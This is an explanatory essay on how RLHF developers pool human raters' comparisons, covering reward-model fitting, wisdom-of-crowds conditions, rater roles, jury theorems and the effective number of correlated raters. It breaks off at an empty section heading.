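# Aggregating Human Feedback Well: Diversity, Independence and Decentralisation of Rater Pools

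## Human feedback and the four conditions for a wise crowd

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A developer recruits raters, shows each of them a prompt with two answers, and asks which answer is better. Each choice is a comparison, the prompt and its answers are an item, and the people whose choices enter one dataset are the rater pool. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that the method is appealing because qualities such as tone, politeness or harmlessness rarely have one correct response that a model could copy, and because people can often compare two answers far more easily than write an ideal one.

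Aggregating human feedback relies on the old idea that many people's combined judgments are better than one person's. This is true only under certain conditions, and a developer who ignores them can pay for many judgments and learn little more than the first few would have shown.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Before the raters begin, the language model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and the developer has usually tuned it further on good answers that people wrote. Four steps follow.

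1. Raters compare answers to the same prompt.
2. The developer pools their comparisons into one dataset.
3. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, so that the answers raters preferred tend to score higher than the ones they passed over.
4. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as.

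Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a 2024 dataset of people's feedback on the answers of several language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model from Google, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was sensible because Zuma had left office in 2018.

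Now suppose ten raters had judged that item and seven had chosen GPT-4's answer. The developer could take a majority vote and keep one label, or keep all ten judgements as separate rows. Either way, the pooling is easy to see. But the method doesn't require more than one rater per item, and the cheapest design uses only one. In that case there is no vote to count, and the pooling happens inside the reward model.

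To see how, take the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. To fit the reward model, the developer looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means maximising the average of log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)) over all n comparisons.

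With seven votes out of ten, the best fit for the South African item on its own is a lead of ln(7/3), or about 0.85 points. With a single vote, it would be an infinite lead, because one out of one is 100%. The rest of the data limits the lead, because the reward model computes every score from features of the text, using one set of weights for all prompts. Raters who see different items can therefore in effect vote on the same feature, such as caveats. If one rater likes GPT-4's caveat about South Africa and another dislikes a similar caveat about Brazil, their votes push the same weights in opposite directions, and the fitted weights end up somewhere in between.

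The formula has no term for the rater, so a thousand comparisons by one person enter the sum in the same way as a thousand comparisons by a thousand people. If most raters share a taste, such as a preference for longer answers, it survives the pooling because it pushes the weights in the same direction on row after row. Step four then trains the language model to satisfy this shared bias. The penalty in that step limits how far training can exploit a flawed score, as Liu and colleagues note, but it doesn't correct the flaw. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and pool the comparisons by fitting the language model to them directly.

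### Galton's ox

The standard illustration of pooled judgment is a contest at the 1906 West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth. Competitors paid sixpence a card to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards afterwards and reported the results in *Vox Populi* (1907). He discarded thirteen cards as defective or illegible and took the median of the other 787 guesses as the crowd's answer. It was 1,207 lb, 0.8% above the true weight of 1,198 lb.

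Those figures are slightly wrong, though people still repeat them, as Dietrich and List (2026) do in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. For *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) went through Galton's papers at University College London and found that the median guess was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb. The median therefore missed by 11 lb, a little under 1%. The mean guess, which Galton published only after a reader of *Nature* regretted its absence, was 1,197 lb, the same as the ox's weight. About half of the competitors missed by 35 lb or more.

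The crowd's exact estimate for the ox is striking, but it is a single case. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) notes that much of the evidence for wise crowds consists of anecdotes like this one. It also points out that the median beats about half of the crowd's guesses, however poor those guesses are. If the truth lies above the median, the median is closer to the truth than every guess below it, and those make up half of all the guesses. The same reasoning applies if the truth lies below the median. Any report that a group outdid most of its members should therefore be judged against a baseline of about half.

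Galton and Perry-Coste also disagreed about who the crowd were. Galton had likened the average competitor to the average voter. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, suspected that the great majority were butchers, farmers and other cattle men, who judge the meat on a living animal as part of their trade. In a letter to *Nature*, Galton (1907) held to his view, partly because the guesses at both ends of the range were so wild, but he admitted that he had no facts to test it with and suggested that future cards include a line for "Occupation". A developer whose dataset records comparisons but nothing about the raters also has no facts to test a view of who they were.

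### Surowiecki's four conditions

In *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), James Surowiecki popularised the ox example and set out four conditions under which he expects a crowd to be accurate. Each condition has a counterpart in a rater pool.

| Condition | In a crowd | In a rater pool |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Each person has some private information, even if it is only an odd reading of known facts. | Raters differ in the knowledge, values and habits of judgment that bear on their answers. |
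| Independence | People do not take their opinions from those around them. | No rater's choice depends on another rater's, or on a source that other raters also consult. |
| Decentralisation | People specialise and use local knowledge. | Raters judge from what they themselves know, and no single party fixes all the prompts, criteria and recruitment. |
| Aggregation | There is some way to turn private judgments into one decision. | A rule turns the comparisons into a label, a score or a distribution. |

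He explains that every guess contains some information and some error. If the errors point in different directions, averaging cancels them and leaves the information. Diversity and independence matter because they keep the errors from all pointing the same way.

The ox contest fits the conditions fairly well. Butchers and farmers took part, and Galton believed that people who knew much less about cattle did too. Each competitor filled in a separate card, with a prize for accuracy and no speeches to sway anyone. They may not have been fully independent, since Galton supposed that some of them relied on whatever information they could pick up. Aggregation happened almost by accident, because the organisers wanted only a winner and nobody would have computed a collective estimate if Galton had not asked for the cards.

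In *Mobbed up*, his review of Surowiecki's book, Sunstein (2004) finds decentralisation the least intuitive of the conditions. One of the book's stories makes it easier to grasp. In May 1968 the American submarine *Scorpion* disappeared in the North Atlantic, and the navy had only a vague idea where. John Craven, a naval officer, wrote out several scenarios for the loss. He asked mathematicians, submarine specialists and salvage men to bet on how likely each one was, without consulting one another. He then combined the bets using Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities given new information, and arrived at a spot that no member of the team had picked. Five months after the disappearance, a navy ship found the wreck 220 yards from it. The people in each trade presumably knew something that the others did not, and Craven's method could use all of it. But Craven wrote the scenarios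 himself, so nobody could bet on an explanation he had left out. Raters who choose between two answers are limited in the same way, because they cannot vote for a third.

Surowiecki sometimes acknowledges that his anecdotes are not tests. On the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, the studio audience picked the right answer 91% of the time, while the friends whom contestants phoned were right almost 65% of the time. He concedes that this comparison would not survive scientific scrutiny, because audiences and friends did not always face the same questions.

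Sunstein, a legal scholar, accepts that groups can be wiser than most of their members, but he argues that the four conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient. When a group includes an expert on the question, the others may do best to listen to that person. And a diverse, independent crowd would still be hopeless at guessing the number of atoms in Galton's ox, because nobody in it knows anything useful about the question. When he asked his law professor colleagues to estimate the weight of the fuel that a space shuttle uses, which is 4.6 million pounds, their average was, he reports, way off. He also says that diversity must be of the right kind, since members of the Flat Earth Society would not have improved NASA's decisions.

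This seems right, and Surowiecki partly agrees, since he too says that a crowd needs some information to begin with. If a hundred varied raters who work alone and cannot read code are asked which of two programs is correct, they may well prefer the one with the more confident explanation. It follows from Condorcet's jury theorem that if each rater is more likely to be wrong than right, adding raters makes the majority worse. The four conditions only help a developer to collect knowledge that the raters already have.

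### Crowds and herds

Suppose a hundred raters all prefer GPT-4's answer about South Africa. Each may have read both answers alone and chosen, or one rater may have posted a choice in a shared chat and the other ninety-nine copied it. The dataset would be identical in both cases, but in the second it would contain only one independent judgment instead of a hundred. If the rater who posted first was mistaken, all hundred ratings would be wrong.

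Agreement alone is therefore no sign of herding. If raters check separately and all find that Ramaphosa is president, they agree because the evidence led each of them to the same answer, and their agreement is good evidence that the answer is right. Raters are herding if they would have chosen differently without the others. Sunstein describes this failure as an information cascade, in which people neglect what they know and follow others' signals. He notes that researchers have found such cascades among doctors making diagnoses and even among federal judges, so expertise does not prevent them. Experiments on social influence have also measured the effect directly. Surowiecki's remedy, which he presents as a paradox, is that each person has to act as an individual for the group to be smart.

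Raters can also lose their independence without speaking to each other. If half of them paste the prompt into the same chatbot and adopt its verdict, they will share its errors. A debatable line in the instructions can cause shared errors across the whole pool, although some common instruction is hard to avoid. Something similar may have happened in Galton's contest, where the guesses spread further below the middle than above it. He thought this might be partly because competitors used only a few different methods or formulas, in which case those who used the same one would have shared its errors.

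### Three ways to scale up

Scaling up human feedback can mean collecting more comparisons, recruiting more raters, or having more raters judge each item. For example, if ten raters each judge a hundred items that nobody else sees, there are at least three ways to double the resulting dataset of 1,000 comparisons.

| Design | Raters | Items | Raters per item | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
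| More comparisons | 10 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| More raters | 20 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| More raters per item | 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |

In all three cases, the count n in the reward model's formula rises from 1,000 to 2,000, so a developer who reported only the size of the dataset would report the same number each time.

Asking the same ten people for more comparisons covers more prompts, which can help a lot. A reward model trained on no comparisons about medicine has to score medical answers using patterns it learned elsewhere, and a few hundred new comparisons may improve it more than any change of raters. But the same raters will still have the same habits. If seven of them favour long answers in the first thousand comparisons, they will very likely favour them in the next thousand, and the reward model will fit that preference more precisely.

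Adding ten raters to a pool of ten brings in new knowledge and tastes if the newcomers differ from the original raters. Ten recruits from the same agency in the same town, trained on the same worked examples, may add little. They still help somewhat, because each person's quirks then affect a twentieth of the data instead of a tenth.

Giving each item to a second rater adds no prompts and, in this example, no people, but it reduces the effect of careless mistakes and lets the developer see where raters disagree. With one label per item, the developer can't tell a question that divides the raters evenly from one on which they all agree.

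Whether more of each helps or only adds copies of the same judgment depends largely on how far the raters' errors move together. Statisticians can express this as an effective number of raters, which is the number of fully independent people who would be as informative as the actual pool. This measure assumes that a rater's judgment can be in error. Galton could check his crowd's estimates against a butcher's scale, but there may be no comparable standard for a caveat about South African politics, and whether a rater who dislikes it has made a mistake depends on what the developer was asking.

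## Deciding what the raters' answers are for

Before recruiting raters, a developer has to decide what it wants to learn from their answers. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. The chatbot gives the usual limit of 4 grams in 24 hours, then adds a joke about pensioners who forget that they have already taken theirs. Raters could tell the developer whether the dose is right, whether people would find the joke offensive, or whether the chatbot should tell such jokes at all. If the developer only asks which of two responses is better, the raters' answers will mix all three judgements.

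Researchers originally designed RLHF for a single person's feedback, but developers now almost always train on comparisons from many people, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out. When those people disagree, it is no longer obvious what the reward model should capture.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under *extension*, they apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under *evidence*, they give the designers new information about the world or about what a community thinks. Under *authority*, they decide how the model should behave because they represent the wider population.

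What the answers are for determines how the developer should respond when it disagrees with the raters. If the raters are an extension of the developer, it can overrule them. If their answers are evidence, the developer should become less sure of its own view. If the raters have authority, the developer has a reason to comply even if it still thinks they are wrong.

| Role | A question about the paracetamol answer | Whom to recruit |
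|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does a joke here fit our style guide? | People who can learn and apply the developer's rules |
| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, is this dose correct? | People who know about medicines |
| Evidence about a community | Would most people in this country find the joke offensive? | A representative sample of the country, or good judges of its opinion |
| Authority | Should the model be able to tell jokes like this? | A random, representative group whose decision the developer will accept |

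### Applying the developer's rules

OpenAI used extension for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. The company's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and Coyne notes that they tended to reject candidate raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

A developer who wants raters to apply its style guide needs consistent raters more than a wise crowd. Differences in values get in the way, and so does decentralisation, because the developer wants to set the criteria itself. Independence still helps in one respect, since raters who copy a colleague will repeat that colleague's misreading of the guide. But they should all consult the same guide, which would threaten their independence if the developer wanted their own opinions.

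Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested how much instructions affect agreement among raters. They split 60 people into three equal groups and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", and average agreement was 74%. Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and average agreement was 94%. The last group answered the same question with only a short definition and reached 73%, so its members probably relied on their own views.

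The groups were small, and high agreement shows only that raters followed the guidelines, not that the guidelines were good. Still, the result suggests that a developer can't get raters to apply its standards just by naming them. OpenAI told its raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne objects that this leaves them unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of harm. If raters guess differently, the dataset will mix answers to several questions, with no record of which question each rater was answering.

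### Is the dose right?

The correct dose of paracetamol doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so raters are useful here only for what they know. Diversity here means differences in knowledge, so the pool doesn't need to match the population. A pharmacist may notice that the answer fails to warn about cold remedies that also contain the drug, and a liver specialist may think of patients for whom 4 grams is too much.

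Independence matters just as much, even among doctors, because they may all look up the dose on the same web page. Decentralisation does too, because a checklist that covers only the number of grams would leave the pharmacist nowhere to mention cold remedies.

None of this requires the general public. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be right if the raters are independent and usually right. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that the theorem might apply equally to an electorate made up only of experts, so it is not necessarily an argument for consulting everybody.

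### Would most people be offended?

To find out how a country would take the joke, a developer can poll a representative sample on whether it offends them, or ask raters to predict how other people would react.

The two questions produce numbers that mean different things. Suppose the joke would offend 30% of adults. In a perfect poll, 30% of raters say that it offends them. If the developer instead asks whether most people would be offended, and every rater predicts correctly, nobody says yes. A developer who reads that second result as 0% of adults being offended is badly wrong.

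Raters give different answers about themselves and about others. For *Don't Take it Personally* (2022), Meaney, Wilson and colleagues analysed ratings of 10,000 texts by 1,821 Americans. Raters who recognised a text as a joke said whether it would offend many people or targeted a group for what it was, and separately whether it hurt them personally or on someone else's behalf. The two scores correlated at 0.60, which is strong but far from perfect. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found a correlation of 0.86 between how offensive a post seemed "to you" and how offensive it could seem "to anyone", falling to 0.70 for vulgar posts. Asking about "anyone" differs from asking about "many people", because one offended person is enough for a yes.

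Raters' own points of view still affect their predictions of other people's reactions. In one joke in Meaney's dataset, the speaker turns out to be blinding children rather than helping blind ones. Women gave it an average of 2.2 for general offence and men gave it 0.17, although both were supposed to be predicting the same public's reaction. The researchers picked the joke from the texts with the widest gaps, and each text had only about 20 ratings, so some of this gap is probably chance. But women also gave higher general offence scores across the dataset. A developer who asks for predictions therefore still needs a mixed pool.

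Asking raters to predict other people's views suits a developer who can reach only a few people in each place. *Mind the Gesture* (2025), a study of which hand gestures cause offence, recruited 268 people from 51 countries. It asked them whether others could see a gesture as offensive, and told them to consider religion, generation and minority views. Each rater could then act as an informant about a culture.

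A poll depends much more on who is in the sample. In Meaney's data, raters aged 56 to 70 were the most likely to give the highest score for general offence. Of the InstructGPT raters who answered a survey about themselves, only about 5% were 55 or older and none were 65 or over. They could have applied a style guide, but polling them would have been a poor way to measure how the public reacts to a joke about pensioners. The seven university-educated raters who labelled harmful jokes for *Harm or Humor* (2026) came from several countries and could explain cultural references, but seven people are too few to represent a country.

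The developer must also say which country it means. For *D3CODE* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues collected offensiveness ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries, and raters in China, Brazil and Egypt gave significantly different labels. All the raters reported good English and came through an online panel, so even this dataset doesn't show what most Egyptians think.

For a poll, diversity has to match the make-up of the population. Independence means that each person reports their own reaction, and decentralisation means that nobody trains them in what to find offensive. The developer set out to measure the percentage of people offended, so it should keep that figure and not reduce it to one majority label.

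### Should the model tell such jokes?

Even if the developer knows that the joke would offend 30% of the country, it still doesn't know whether the model should tell the joke. Raters who agree about the facts may still disagree about that.

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented rules for four settings: office or school clothes, school meals, pets in flats and online comments. Some raters said only whether certain features were present, such as high sugar content in a meal, and the researchers counted a violation if any banned feature was there. Other raters saw the rule and judged whether the object broke it. Each setting had 2,000 objects, with 20 raters per object in each condition. Raters were less likely to find a violation when they judged it directly, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and by under 8 for clothes and comments.

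The comments are most like the joke, so the effect there might be modest. These raters were also judging whether something broke an existing rule, not whether the rule should exist. Still, the experiment gives developers good reason to ask about permission directly instead of inferring it from offence. Separate groups should probably answer the two questions, because the order of the questions can affect the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when a question about offensive language came before it.

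Coyne sets two requirements for giving raters authority over the answer. The raters must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the developer must consent to giving them this role. He compares such raters to a "mini-legislature". A suitable question would ask them whether the system should be able to produce the joke, or address them explicitly as representatives of their community.

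Diversity now means fair representation, though small minorities may deserve more influence than their numbers would give them. Raters must be independent of the developer, but they needn't be independent of one another, as Surowiecki's crowd was. They can debate as legislators do, and the result is still sound if a good argument leads some of them to change sides.

Decentralisation matters most here, because the developer could take back the decision by choosing the members or removing dissenters. Coyne allows the developer to set the question and the method of counting, provided that it does not interfere afterwards. That seems generous, since whoever writes the question can determine much of the answer. He also counts jury learning as giving raters authority, though whoever builds the classifier chooses which groups of raters decide, and in what proportions. By his own requirements, this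 seems to give the developer more authority than the raters.

Coyne would leave matters of style to developers, who have rights over their own products, and give the public a say in matters of political controversy. A joke about pensioners falls somewhere between. A useful test from Steingrüber and Baum is whether users can easily go elsewhere. If one chatbot among many refuses to tell such jokes, it coerces its users no more than a supermarket that sells only vegan food. But if a health service makes a single chatbot the only way to book an appointment, its users cannot go elsewhere. For most chatbots, then, a style guide seems enough, without a legislature. The test covers only users, however, and a joke can also affect pensioners who have never opened the app.

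### Preferences and true answers

Someone might object that a crowd can be wise only about questions with true answers. Galton could check the crowd's guesses by weighing the ox, but there is no comparable way to check ratings of how funny a joke is. Steingrüber and Baum make a version of this objection. The jury theorem assumes that there is a fact about the matter under vote, yet people often want a democratic process for values precisely because they are unsure that such facts exist, so they can't easily rely on the theorem as well.

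For the poll, this objection has a good answer. Let θ be the share of a country's adults whom the joke would offend. Whether the joke is "really" offensive may have no answer, but θ does. If the developer draws adults at random and records 1 for each offended person and 0 for everyone else, the average estimates θ, with a standard error of

√(θ(1 − θ)/n)

for n independent raters. With θ at 30%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points for 20 raters and 1 point for 2,000. The developer could check the estimate against a larger survey.

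On this view, a rater who laughs and a rater who takes offence are both reporting correctly. Mistakes come from sampling, when the developer asks too few people or the wrong ones. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite research on two preference datasets in which raters disagreed about more than 30% of the examples. That research attributed fewer than a quarter of the disagreements to pure error. A developer who treats all the rest as noise discards information about what people want.

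Treating raters' answers as an authority needs a different reply, because the aim is legitimacy rather than accuracy. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that a democratic process can show that people have actively endorsed a principle, which goes beyond any argument that the principle is justified. A perfect poll can't do this if the developer is free to ignore it. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) notes that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms, so a legitimate process can still produce a bad rule. It adds that in practice "aggregate preference" means whichever preferences happened to be sampled within the annotation budget. A pool chosen this way provides neither an accurate poll nor a legitimate decision.

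These replies work only up to a point, because no value of θ determines what the model should do. A developer might reasonably drop a joke that badly hurts 5% of people and keep one that mildly annoys 40%, and the poll can't settle that choice. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence about alignment but not as its final standard. It also warns that one moderate answer can hide clusters of people with incompatible values. For example, a toned-down version of a joke might please nobody if half the country loves the original and half hates it.

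Raters may also have no settled opinion to measure. Gabriel observes that people's preferences are often inconsistent. If the order of the questions changes the replies, the questionnaire has partly created the opinion it is meant to measure. Collecting more replies to the same questionnaire would give a more precise estimate of that artefact.

Legitimacy has its own difficulties. Any voting procedure rests on values, such as equality between voters, and Steingrüber and Baum ask what justifies these values to someone who rejects them. They also worry that the principles everyone can agree on may be too thin to guide a model. Everyone might support "Be respectful" without that settling the case of the pensioner joke. In their view, RLHF is also a way to build values into a model, not to choose them, so a large rater pool doesn't amount to a vote.

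### What a wider pool would notice

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* that plural feedback makes a model more reliable as well as fairer. On their view, wide recruitment is needed for questions of fact too, and not only for polls and for authority, as it has seemed so far. They give three reasons.

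Knowledge is spread across people, so an organisation that consults staff at every level learns more about itself than one that asks only its managers. Comparing viewpoints also exposes assumptions that each side had not noticed it was making. People's social position affects what they notice, even in science. Primatologists used to explain social hierarchies mainly by what male animals did, and this bias became apparent only when more women entered the field.

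González Barman and colleagues argue, following the philosopher Heather Douglas, that factual inquiry already involves values, because deciding whether the evidence for a claim is strong enough means weighing how bad it would be to get it wrong. A critic could object that letting values in makes the inquiry less objective, but González Barman and colleagues look for objectivity in open discussion among varied people, not in the absence of values.

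Their argument is convincing for errors linked to social position. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found that people over 60 tended to rate messages as more offensive than middle-aged people did, and that classifiers trained on white raters' labels may underestimate offence to Black and Asian people. Without those groups in the pool, the raters could agree perfectly and all miss the problem. A wider pool might also catch gaps in the paracetamol answer. An older rater might point out that people do lose track of their tablets, and that the useful addition would have been advice on what to do then.

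The women who exposed the bias in primatology were trained researchers who could publish their reasons, whereas a rater who clicks on answer B gives none. Two raters who have spotted a real flaw will lose a vote to eight who have not. The example therefore supports both recruiting more widely and giving raters a way to explain their choices. González Barman and colleagues propose discussions and written feedback, although discussion brings back the risk of herding.

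They also concede that raters without expertise may make a model less accurate. As a possible example, they mention research in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, and ask whether more varied users played a part. They offer no evidence of a link, and other changes to the model could explain the drop.

Giving uninformed people an equal vote can make a majority less accurate. Suppose three pharmacists each judge doses correctly 90% of the time and err independently. Their majority will be right 97% of the time. If eight people who know nothing about medicines and guess at random also get an equal vote, the majority of all eleven will be right only 79% of the time. If the eight have instead picked up a popular misconception and are right just 30% of the time, the figure falls to 38%.

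A reward model that keeps every judgment as a separate row handles the guessers better. On average they shrink the correct answer's lead from 2.2 points to about 0.4, but more data will make that small lead easier to detect. The misinformed raters put the wrong answer ahead, so more data from them will only strengthen the evidence for it.

González Barman and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters with relevant expertise, which would let a developer keep a wide pool without counting everyone equally on doses. A simpler precaution is to let raters say that they can't judge, as Meaney's and Davani's raters could. Developers often discard such replies, which is sensible for the dose but riskier for the joke, because in both studies women and the oldest raters used the option more often, and someone who doesn't get a joke might still be offended by it.

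## Calculating what extra raters add

Once a developer knows what it wants from its raters, it can estimate how much a larger pool would help. The benefit depends on how accurate individual raters are and how often they make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are easy to overlook because they don't show up in any one rater's record, but in a large pool they usually matter more than individual accuracy.

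### Majority votes

The oldest result of this kind is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, such as whether a chatbot has given the right dose of paracetamol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two premises in modern form:

1. Every rater has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half.
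2. Whether one rater is right is independent of whether any other rater is.

If both premises hold, the majority of an odd number of raters becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1. With three raters, all three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p). If p is 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65%. Larger groups need more terms of the same kind.

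| Raters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 45% of the time | Each right 70% of the time on three-quarters of items, 30% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% | 75% |

At 45%, by contrast, a majority of 101 reaches the right answer just 16% of the time.

The last column is probably closer to real life. These raters are also right 60% of the time overall, but a quarter of the items mislead them, perhaps because of a popular misconception about the drug. A majority of 101 gets nearly all the ordinary items right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy is 75%, and adding more raters won't raise it.

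Nobody in this example copies anyone else, but votes can be correlated without copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that even secret votes are correlated if they are based on the same evidence or habits of thought. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem that allows for this, and concluded that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer.

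Condorcet's more optimistic conclusion is hard to rescue by describing the situation more fully. Once a developer accounts for the raters' shared misconception, their remaining errors may well be independent, but the developer can no longer assume that the raters are usually right about the item. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

The problem is hard to see in small trials. With three raters per item, the pool with a misconception is right 64% of the time and the pool without one 65%. A developer could not tell from these figures that adding raters would move the first pool towards 75% and the second towards nearly 100%.

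### The error of an average

Raters often give a number instead of a vote. Suppose they estimate what percentage of adults a joke would offend, and the developer averages their estimates. Each rater's error on a joke is the shared bias b, which is the average error over all raters and jokes, plus a remainder specific to that rater and joke. The remainders average zero, and their variance σ² is the average of their squares. The error correlation ρ measures how closely two raters' remainders move together from joke to joke. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

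The expected squared error of the average of n raters is then

b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second part comes from squaring the sum of the n leftovers. This produces n squares, which average σ² each, and n(n − 1) products of two different raters' leftovers, which average ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives σ²/n + ρσ²(n − 1)/n, and rearranging gives the formula. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, expresses the same result in terms of bias, variance and covariance.

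If raters think the public is more easily offended than it is, they will overestimate the offence across jokes, and that error goes into b². If they have all just read about a row over one comedian, they may overestimate the offence his jokes cause and underestimate it for another comedian's. Errors like these go into σ²ρ. The remaining term, σ²(1 − ρ)/n, comes from each rater's own slips and quirks and is the only one that shrinks as the pool grows.

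Suppose the shared bias is 5 percentage points, σ is 20 points and ρ is 0.1.

| Raters | Shared bias, b² | Errors shared on an item, σ²ρ | Individual errors, σ²(1 − ρ)/n | Total | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 40 | 360 | 425 | 20.6 points |
| 10 | 25 | 40 | 36 | 101 | 10.0 points |
| 100 | 25 | 40 | 3.6 | 68.6 | 8.3 points |
| 1,000 | 25 | 40 | 0.4 | 65.4 | 8.1 points |

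Going from one rater to ten halves the typical error, but going from 100 to 1,000 reduces it by only 0.2 points. A developer who already has 100 raters would gain much more by halving ρ, which lowers the error to 7.0 points, or by removing the bias, which lowers it to 6.6.

If the developer wants to estimate the average offence caused by all of a model's jokes, asking about more jokes can reduce errors that adding raters can't. The errors that raters share on one joke will tend to cancel those they share on another. The bias they share across all jokes won't cancel, because it has the same direction every time.

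### What diversity contributes

The error formula describes what to expect on average over many items. Page's diversity prediction theorem describes one set of estimates of one quantity:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

Suppose a joke would offend 30% of adults and three raters guess 20%, 35% and 50%. Their average guess is 35%, so its squared error is 25. The raters' own squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. Their squared distances from the average guess are 225, 0 and 225, which average 150. This last average is Page's measure of diversity. Subtracting it from the raters' average squared error gives the squared error of their average guess, 175 − 150 = 25.

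The theorem holds for any set of guesses. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) stresses that it is a mathematical fact, not a pattern observed in crowds. The theorem also implies that the average of the guesses is, in expectation, at least as good as a guess picked at random from the group.

Choosing raters who disagree more does not necessarily make the crowd's answer more accurate. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), a critique of Page's work, points out that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the theorem. Suppose the three raters guess 5, 35 and 65 instead. Diversity rises from 150 to 600, but the average squared error also rises, from 175 to 625, so the crowd's answer is still 35 and no more accurate than before. If every rater were perfectly accurate, the crowd would have no error despite having no diversity.

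Diversity helps when it doesn't make individual raters less accurate. Suppose the true value is 30 and two raters both guess 40. Their average is 10 points too high. If one of them guessed 20 instead, that rater would be no more accurate, but the average would be exactly right. A developer should therefore look for people who are about as accurate as its present raters but tend to make different errors. Adding them lowers ρ in the error formula without raising σ².

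### The effective number of raters

The effective number of raters expresses the cost of correlation as a headcount. If N fully independent raters had the same σ², the variance of their average would be σ²/N. For n correlated raters it is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. Setting the two equal gives

N = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Statisticians call this the Kish formula. With 100 raters and a ρ of 0.1, N is 100/10.9, or 9.2. Adding another hundred raters of the same kind would raise N only to 9.6, while halving ρ among the original hundred would raise it to 16.8.

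| Error correlation ρ | 10 raters | 100 raters | 200 raters | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 66.9 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The effective number of raters, N, never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between raters, however many people join the pool. A pool reaches half of that ceiling with 1/ρ − 1 raters, which is 9 people when ρ is 0.1 and 99 when it is 0.01. Whether a pool of fifty is too small or larger than necessary therefore depends on ρ, which cannot be determined from the number of raters.

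A high N doesn't show that the average is accurate, because the formula leaves out the bias, b. A hundred independent raters with the same bias have an effective number of 100, but they are all wrong in the same direction.

Good estimates of ρ for people who rate chatbots are scarce. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasts by language models, cites work by Mannes and colleagues for a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.2, no crowd would be worth more than five independent forecasters. But forecasters often follow the same news, and ρ may be lower among raters who judge whether a poem is moving.

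The value of ρ also depends on what the answers are for. In a poll, an error is how far an answer differs from the population's view, so people recruited at random have a ρ of about zero however similar their opinions are. If the developer recruits everyone through one agency whose members lean the same way, their answers will all differ from the population's view in the same direction.

### Many labels from a few people

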